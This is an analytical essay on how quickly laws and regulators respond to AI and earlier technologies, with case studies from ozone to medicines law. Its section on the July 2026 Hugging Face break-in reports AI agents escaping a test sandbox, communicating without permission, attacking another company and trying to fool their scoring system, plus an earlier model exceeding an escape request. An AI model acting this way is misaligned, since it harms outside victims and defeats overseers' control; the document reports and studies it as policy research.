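The Omnibus suggests that the EU can amend the Act quickly. It went from proposal to publication in eight months, about a fifth of the time the Act took. Most of it relaxed duties or moved dates, which may be easier to agree on than new obligations, but it also banned AI systems that make sexual images without consent. Niestadt does not list the ban among the Commission's main proposed changes, so the legislators seem to have added it during negotiations. It applied barely a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The harm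 was easy to recognise and few people would defend the product, so the ban is a poor guide to how fast the EU could act on a disputed risk.

Within this one law, the lag ranges from about a year for the ban to more than seven years for AI in Annex I products, so any single figure for "the EU's lag" is misleading. The figures also do not cover countries with a single legislature, regulators acting under older laws, or technologies other than AI. Most importantly, they measure only time, so they cannot show whether the delay caused damage or was destabilising. No one can yet compare hiring or lending before and after the high-risk rules, because those rules do not yet apply.

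## Evidence that institutions can keep up: gradual adoption, existing law and quick regulators

Even when a new law takes as long as the AI Act did, the delay may do little damage if people adopt the technology slowly, or if an older law or a faster regulator deals with the harm first. Each of these has happened with AI, though only for some kinds of harm.

### The case for gradual adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast models improve. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but spread slowly enough for people to adapt. They separate invention (a better method, such as a new language model), innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use the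 product) and diffusion (its spread through society). Diffusion may require firms to reorganise and laws to change, so the economy need not change suddenly when methods do.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

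Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already concluded.

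If harm comes mainly through use, regulators have until use spreads to act, which may be long after a model first becomes capable. However, regulation also slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite US supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act as examples, and the EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The slow adoption they describe therefore does not show how fast AI would spread if regulators fell behind.

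### What the 2026 surveys measure

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Three newer sources allow a similar comparison. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* is an ongoing survey of American employees. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, another national survey. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Epoch AI asked 1,106 workers about ten common tasks.

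| What the survey measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Access:** employees who say their organisation has adopted AI | 49% | Gallup, August |
| **Occasional use:** employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup, August |
| **Frequent use:** at least a few times a week | 32% | Gallup, August |
| **Daily use** | 16% | Gallup, August |
| **Intensity:** share of all work hours involving generative AI | 6.3% | Nordqvist, May |
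| **Reliance:** workers who say AI has taken over a task once given to another person | 20% | Epoch AI, July |
| **Reorganisation:** employees at AI-adopting organisations who strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done | 14% | Gallup, May |

These figures fit the gradual view fairly well, since about half of employees have tried AI at work but few report that it has transformed their workplace. The rate of change is less clear. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later. At that rate, the saving doubles about every 29 months. By contrast, Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to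 19% in August. That share doubled every four to five months, almost as fast as METR's measure of capability.

In the simple model of delayed control, a regulator can stabilise a growing problem only if the delay is shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. If harm grew in step with the hours saved, the limit would be about 42 months, slightly longer than the 39 months the EU took to pass the AI Act. If harm grew in step with near-daily use, the limit would be six or seven months. Neither trend is well established, and near-daily use could double at most twice more before it reached nearly everyone. Epoch AI has also changed the question, so its October poll, described in *Polling on AI usage* (2026), no longer separates people who use AI five days a week from those who use it six or seven.

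National averages also hide differences between occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. In science occupations, the share of work hours involving AI rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in the year to mid-2026, according to another series from the tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. That series is erratic (it stood at 12.7% one quarter earlier), but it suggests that a regulator of laboratories has less time to respond than the national figures imply.

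None of these surveys directly measures how much people rely on AI for important work, which matters most for the risk of dependence. An hour spent polishing emails counts as much as an hour spent deciding who gets a loan. A bank could use AI in only 1% of its working hours and still depend on it for all its fraud checks.

Epoch AI's survey comes closest. Software design was the task AI had taken over most, yet only 10% of the workers who do it said AI performed all or nearly all of it. But workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. This could be because the outputs were good or because workers had stopped checking them carefully, and the survey doesn't show which.

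### Harms that do not wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their argument has a limit, because an attacker can misuse an AI model at once, without waiting for an organisation to redesign its work. For misuse, they therefore rely on resilience, which means strengthening defences instead of restricting models. For example, hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own security flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully.

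Narayanan and Kapoor have a good precedent in software security. Automated tools have long found flaws at a scale no human expert can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

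But resilience depends on legislatures funding it and agencies working together, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the American state as "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points." They also think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Their remedy for misuse therefore needs quick, competent public institutions, which people who worry about institutional lag think are missing.

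Slow adoption also does not protect against accidents during development. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the harm did not depend on how many customers had adopted them. This incident is a clear exception to the view in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment.

### Law that is already on the books

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that lawmakers should rarely try to keep up with technology. Courts already have general rules on negligence, contracts, fraud and crime, which apply whatever tool caused the harm. Dickinson describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for instance, first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared it.

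Dickinson mainly objects that early statutes lock in answers before anyone understands the problem, and that large companies have the most influence over what goes into them. A Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages illustrates the second danger. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson also argues that procedural demands have made agencies reluctant to update their rules, so a law written for one technology may soon be out of date. Dickinson thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". This goes further than the argument for the option value of waiting, under which regulators would still adopt a new rule if the evidence supported one.

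William Ogburn's history of industrial accidents poses a problem for Dickinson because it shows that an old rule can cover a new harm without dealing with it well. General-purpose negligence law applied to the new factories, yet injured workers had to wait about half a century for statutes that compensated them.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science, technology and law at Harvard University, has a different objection to the idea that law lags behind technology. In books such as *Science at the Bar* (1995) and *The Ethics of Invention* (2016), she treats law and technology as shaping each other from the start. For example, the US Supreme Court helped turn genetic engineering into an industry when it allowed a patent on a living bacterium in 1980. Describing law as merely trailing behind technology overlooks the rules that helped shape that technology.

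Many such rules have shaped AI. Trade-secret law lets companies keep their training data and test results private. American law lets them release a chatbot without anyone's approval, whereas drug makers must first show that a drug is safe and works. The minimum age of 13 that many online services set comes from a 1998 US children's privacy law. If Jasanoff is right, changing one of these background rules may sometimes shorten the lag, and could be quicker than building a new regime.

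### The states' suits against OpenAI

The lawsuits against OpenAI test how well existing law works. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states' main claim is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The complaints cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide or delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

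How quickly the law responded depends on which harm we measure from. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI four months later, but the first state suit came 14 months after his death. The states responded faster to autonomous agents. Their October complaints cite the break-in at Hugging Face three months earlier, and Iowa's includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. This supports Dickinson, because the attorneys general did not need a new statute on agents to bring that claim.

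State consumer-protection laws generally let courts order companies to change their conduct, pay penalties and compensate customers, but filing a complaint does not stop the harm, and courts can take years. The nearest precedent is the action that 42 attorneys general took against Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users. Meta settled in August 2026, almost three years later. If the October cases against OpenAI take as long, they will end in the second half of 2029. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts Meta's settlement at $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI* says the states' legal approach won $942 million.

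The risk of paying such sums may change a company's behaviour before any court rules. In August 2026, two months after Florida sued, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. If the suit was the reason, existing law had a practical effect quickly. But OpenAI also faced private lawsuits and bad publicity, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Florida's suit prompted the change.

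The suits also show the limits of this kind of law. Consumer-protection law mainly protects people whom a seller has misled or treated unfairly, but Hugging Face was the target of an attack, not a customer. California has sued separately over the break-in. Compensation cannot reverse a death, and a court order against OpenAI would not recall a dangerous model that people had already downloaded from another source. Workers who lose their jobs to AI usually have no claim, because replacing them is legal.

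Ryan Long raises the problem of enforcement capacity in *AI v. the Law*. Enforcers used to pursue targets such as a phone spammer in Kansas, but people who use AI for fraud are often hard to identify. Existing law may apply to all of them even if enforcers can act against very few.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, also relies on its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. It began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*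 (2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

A few months from incident to formal demand is quick, and on Liu's test the formal inquiry has ended the response stage. But the FTC had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI in July 2023, over ChatGPT's false statements about real people and the security of users' data. More than three years later, the agency was again gathering documents from the company. This is a strong reason to measure institutional lag to the first practical effect rather than the first official act.

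The FTC's remedies are limited too. It can order a company to change its practices, and it has made some companies delete algorithms built on improperly collected data. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, only for breaking an FTC order or a specific rule.

### China's 18 weeks

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the binding rules took effect on 15 August, 18 weeks after the draft. Companies whose services could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Chinese search company Baidu opened Ernie Bot, one of the country's best-known chatbots, to the general public on 31 August, 16 days later. Measured by whether rules were in force before that launch, China had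 no regulatory lag.

The 18 weeks do not include earlier work. China already had rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and on synthetic media, completed just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023) describes how regulators reused tools such as the algorithm register from one set of rules to the next. The agencies also acted on their own authority, so they did not have to wait for a legislative vote.

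The first draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. Companies could hardly have met these demands. After a month of public comment, the final version required only effective measures to improve the data, dropped the three-month limit, and exempted systems not offered to the public. Fast drafting produced a bad first attempt, but the comment period was enough to correct much of it.

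A more serious drawback of China's speed was the loss of political freedom. The rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", and companies had to satisfy censors before releasing their services to the public. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so the rules did not stop the industry from growing. But they mainly control what chatbots say, so they don't show that China dealt equally quickly with cyberattacks or job losses.

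### Italy's ten days

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante said OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for users to object to training on their data.

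The Garante acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018. Data protection authorities across Europe had the same powers, but none of the others blocked ChatGPT that spring. The law made a quick response possible, but the response also depended on a regulator that was unusually willing to act.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, estimated in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. The use of tools for evading the block also rose. Their later study of a larger group, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better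 code. The economic cost was probably smaller than the first estimate suggested.

Users got better privacy notices within a month of Italy's quick order, but the harder question of when a company may train on personal data without consent stayed open far longer. The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, almost 21 months after the order. By then OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Garante passed the remaining questions to the Irish authority. OpenAI called the €15 million fine disproportionate and contested it.

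### The delays that remain

Measured from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the first official responses varied by more than three years.

| Response | Months after release | What it had changed at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | 4 | OpenAI had to stop processing Italian users' data |
| The FTC's first inquiry into OpenAI | 7 | Nothing yet for users |
| China's generative AI rules | 8 | Public services needed a security assessment |
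| EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 | Duties were binding, but the Commission could not yet enforce them |
| Florida's suit | 42 | Nothing yet ordered by a court |
| The eight states' suits | 46 | Nothing yet ordered by a court |

The comparison makes the states look slower than they were, because some of the harms they cite happened years after the release. But it does show that the response stage can shrink to days or weeks when a regulator already has the legal power, can identify the company responsible and knows about the harm.

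Observational lag is harder to shorten this way. The Garante could act in ten days because the data leak was public, but the FTC still had to ask companies for records of incidents months after the break-in. Quick action can also postpone difficult decisions. Italy put off deciding whether training was lawful, and China did not publish detailed technical requirements for its security assessments until February 2024, six months after its rules took effect.

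Gradual adoption, existing law and quick regulators do very little to reduce distributive lag. Slow adoption may give governments years to prepare for job losses, but they must use that time to fund retraining or benefits, and neither the lawsuits nor the quick regulators do this. A faster privacy order or a successful suit over deceptive advertising would not have helped the imaginary claims handlers who waited 30 months for retraining grants.

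## Case histories: from first warning to binding rule

Italy's privacy regulator and the American states were responding to harms that were already public. The whole lag has to be measured from the first warning, which is easier for older technologies because more of the outcome is known. The table compares four older technologies with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A warning counts as credible if experts or officials made it publicly and gave reasons. American medicines law has two rows because Congress changed it after two disasters.

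| Case | First credible warning | First visible harm | First binding response | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | June 1974 | May 1985 | September 1987 | Strong |
| Medicines: a poisonous syrup | 1933 | Autumn 1937 | June 1938 | Strong |
| Medicines: thalidomide | December 1960 | November 1961 | October 1962 | Mixed |
| Recombinant DNA | September 1973 | None known | June 1976 | Unclear, because the hazard may never have existed |
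| Stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 | January 2010 | May 2010 | June 2010 | Mixed |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | April 2026 | July 2026 | No new rule by mid-November 2026 | Too early to tell |

In the first five rows, the time from warning to rule ranged from five months to 13 years. Where there was visible harm, a rule followed within 28 months of the harm, no matter how much earlier the warning had come.

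These dates depend on judgement, as Ogburn's did. The lag for fast trading grows from five months to more than 22 years if the warning is dated to the crash of October 1987. The ozone lag shrinks to four years if an American ban on some uses of the chemicals counts as the first binding response.

### The ozone hole that no model predicted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards for years before ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms from them. A single chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it emerges from each round of reactions unchanged.

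The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. The next year, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. The models had left out the winter clouds over Antarctica, on which the chlorine reactions run much faster. A NASA satellite had measured the low values too, but its software flagged them as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

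The ozone hole is good historical evidence that some thresholds become visible only after they are crossed. It had begun to form by about 1980, while official estimates of the danger were falling. But the 1974 warning had identified the right chemicals, so governments could have avoided the threshold by acting on that warning, even though nobody knew the threshold existed.

In March 1985, two months before the British report, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to further talks but required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the ozone hole had little influence on the talks because its cause was still unproven. The protocol let its members tighten limits on listed chemicals without a new treaty, and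 within three years they had agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere has fallen since the 1990s, and in 2016 Susan Solomon and colleagues reported the first signs of healing over Antarctica. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone there should return to its 1980 level in about 2066. CFCs last for decades, so some of the gas released during the 13-year lag is still in the atmosphere. The delay increased and prolonged the damage, but it did not cause the growing swings seen in the models of delayed control.

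### Medicines law and the bills already in Congress

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as a raspberry-flavoured syrup. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law at the time did not require companies to test a medicine for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the syrup only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it contained none.

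FDA officials had been campaigning for a stronger law since 1933, and a bill had been stuck in Congress for most of that time. Congress passed it within nine months of the deaths, adding a requirement that companies give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and in September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data. At the end of December, a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked the drug to nerve damage, and Kelsey asked about that too. In November 1961, doctors connected thalidomide to severe birth defects. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, around half of them in West Germany. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States.

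The comparison is strong evidence that the 1938 law worked, although the outcome also depended on a persistent reviewer. Kelsey was not looking for birth defects at first, but the general duty to prove safety protected against a danger that nobody had specified. This is an advantage over rules written for one known hazard.

In July 1962 the American public learned how close the country had come to a thalidomide disaster, and a new law followed in less than three months. Again, a bill already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced it in 1961, mainly to lower drug prices. Congress dropped most of the price measures and kept a requirement that companies prove their drugs effective. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug did work as a sedative. Other provisions addressed the disaster more directly, including tighter control of drug trials, since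 the company had already given the pills to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients.

The effectiveness rule helped with a different problem, drugs that did not work. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 older products and judged more than 1,000 ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Later economists disputed how much of the decline the law had caused.

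### A pause before any harm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1973 researchers at a conference learned how easy this had become and published a letter warning that some combinations might be dangerous. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on principles for resuming most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

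The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded laboratories, but these made up most of the American field, and a laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its funding. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in the following years and passed none.

This is the only case in which institutions acted before any harm, and they had unusual advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, the people doing it raised the alarm themselves, and a single agency paid for much of it. Most of the leading scientists had no product to sell yet. None of this applies to the companies that build the most capable AI models.

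Nobody knows whether the guidelines prevented an accident. Later experiments suggested that the early fears were exaggerated, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. It could do this easily because they were guidelines, whereas a statute based on the fears of 1976 would probably have taken much longer to loosen.

### Trading halts that work in seconds

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. Some shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000. In January of that year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had publicly asked whether high-speed automated trading created risks for the whole system.

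After the crash of October 1987, exchanges introduced rules to halt all trading if the market fell too far. In 2010 the smallest fall that could trigger a halt was 10%, and after 2.30 p.m. even a fall of that size would not have stopped trading. That year's plunge came at about 2.45. The computers of a Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading there for five seconds, which did more good than the market-wide rules. Prices on that exchange steadied as soon as trading resumed, and the rest of the market followed.

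Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved automatic five-minute pauses in trading of any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes. It did not publish its findings on the cause until September. A trading halt can work without an agreed explanation of the crash, so regulators can avoid the evidence dilemma when a response is brief and causes little disruption.

The later record of trading halts is mixed. Exchanges lowered the triggers for halting the whole market, and these halts took effect four times in March 2020 without a breakdown. Nobody knows what would have happened without them. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in trading individual securities made it harder for traders to value funds that held many different shares.

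China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced rules that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the halts could trap them, the market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the system. This is the clearest example of stability risk among these cases, because the halts appear to have made the sell-off worse. The problem was the thresholds rather than delay, since the halts took effect instantly.

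### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a research prototype that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible.

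METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Outsiders did not correct the original account until late August, and they could do so only because OpenAI gave them access.

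METR's report is the best independent evidence, but it is incomplete. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own handling of the affair. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the researchers say this removed almost nothing important to their conclusions.

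Outsiders had reason to expect something like this. KQED recounts that in April 2026 a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a closed system, and it did more than requested. The Decoder reported that by late July METR had also documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. These warnings showed that agents could escape, but not where or when one would escape next.

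OpenAI had more specific warnings. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) traces the activity that led to the break-in back to May. OpenAI later admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The company therefore already had data showing the danger, and better monitoring might have caught it. The break-in followed a missed warning, unlike the ozone hole, which surprised even the experts.

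The main dates, from Forlini and METR, show how slowly the news reached the people responsible.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The agents begin to communicate with each other |
| 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 | Hugging Face, which has already stopped the intrusion, announces it without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are safe |
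| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The victim stopped the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew about it. OpenAI's observational lag was nine days from the start of the attack, and the public's was ten. Both lags were short compared with the 14 months in the imaginary insurance case, but the attack was largely over within three days, so a regulator who relied on OpenAI for a warning would have had no lead time.

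### From disclosure to California's suit

California had the first American law on the safety of the most capable AI models, but its reporting duty did not apply to OpenAI's test. According to KQED, companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes tests of that kind.

Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, according to a Reuters report republished by Lieu's office. In August another representative tried to add rules on containing models to a bill already before the House, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

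Most other officials sought information. On 3 August, two leaders of a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded information the same month, and Alabama, one of its members, followed with a subpoena on 24 August. In September, Solender and Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Josh Hawley, a Republican, was leading a Senate investigation. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies also covered the break-in.

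In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" and complained that the company had not released its logs. More than two months after the disclosure, officials were still trying to establish what had happened, so their observational lag had not ended.

It was also unclear which law OpenAI might have broken, according to Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. The main federal hacking statute largely punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI says it never intended its agents to do so.

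California took a different route, opening a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's disclosure. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", an old legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

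The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

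Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The court may therefore have to examine what OpenAI knew and when, which could produce a better record of the early warnings than any public source so far. The lawsuit may take a long time. Local governments in California sued paint companies over lead in 2000, also for public nuisance, and the case settled only in 2019.

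The first practical effect came from OpenAI itself, which said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Pressure from officials and the company's plan to go public may both have contributed.

### Whether crises activate what already exists

Four months before the break-in, the London policy institute Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study of how an AI crisis might lead to international rules. In it, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms "but rarely create them from scratch." A crisis focuses attention and temporarily weakens opponents, but officials have little time to invent anything new, so they use the laws, institutions and draft agreements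 they already have.

The argument is based mainly on three cases. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries used powers they already had, and governments built stricter banking rules on existing institutions. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain responded by strengthening its new cybersecurity centre, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 was large enough to force cooperation, yet governments disputed its origin and the World Health Organization could not compel anyone, so the pandemic produced few lasting international rules.

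Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, it falls in a field with trusted experts, and institutions already exist to handle it. They drew these conditions from the same cases that illustrate them, so other cases would test them better.

| Case | Already in place | New |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | The Vienna Convention and national limits on spray cans | Binding international cuts |
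| Medicines, 1938 | A bill pending since 1933 | Evidence of safety before sale |
| Medicines, 1962 | The FDA's safety review and Kefauver's bill | Stricter control of drug trials |
| Recombinant DNA | The NIH's power to set conditions on grants | Containment rules for each type of experiment |
| Crash of 2010 | Market-wide halts and the SEC's authority over exchanges | Pauses for individual shares |
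| Hugging Face | State nuisance and consumer law, and federal inquiries | Only proposals by mid-November |

All six rows fit the finding, but almost any row would, because nearly every official response uses some existing agency or law. A stricter version, that the decisive part of the response existed before the crisis, is true of only some cases. The trading pauses adapted an old idea, but the requirement that later kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies did not enter the 1938 bill until after the deaths.

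The recombinant DNA case also shows that a crisis is not always necessary. The ozone case does too, if Benedick is right that the ozone hole did little to shape the treaty. Mechanisms prepared in advance may matter more than the crisis that triggers them. Wilkinson and colleagues give an example from the ozone treaty. A draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016.

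An existing mechanism may also fit the problem badly. Kefauver's bill was mostly about prices, and California is using nuisance law against a software failure because its AI law did not cover the failure. When OpenAI restructured, less than nine months before the break-in, California had even obtained the company's promise that safety would come first (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

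The break-in was unlikely to prompt international action under Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions. Its cause was fairly clear and cybersecurity has trusted experts, but the direct damage fell mainly on one company, so rival governments shared no loss. The response so far resembles the one to WannaCry, with much activity inside one country but little cooperation between countries.

### Late lessons and claimed false alarms

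The largest collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes, with 14 case studies in 2001 and 20 more in 2013. In one of the most striking cases, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harmful. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, so the lag was 33 or 101 years, depending on which response counts.

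Critics of precaution reply that governments also act on warnings that turn out to be wrong, but few of the cases they cite show this. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They found only four in which a government had regulated as a precaution and later evidence showed that the regulation was unnecessary. In most of the others, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, or no government had regulated at all.

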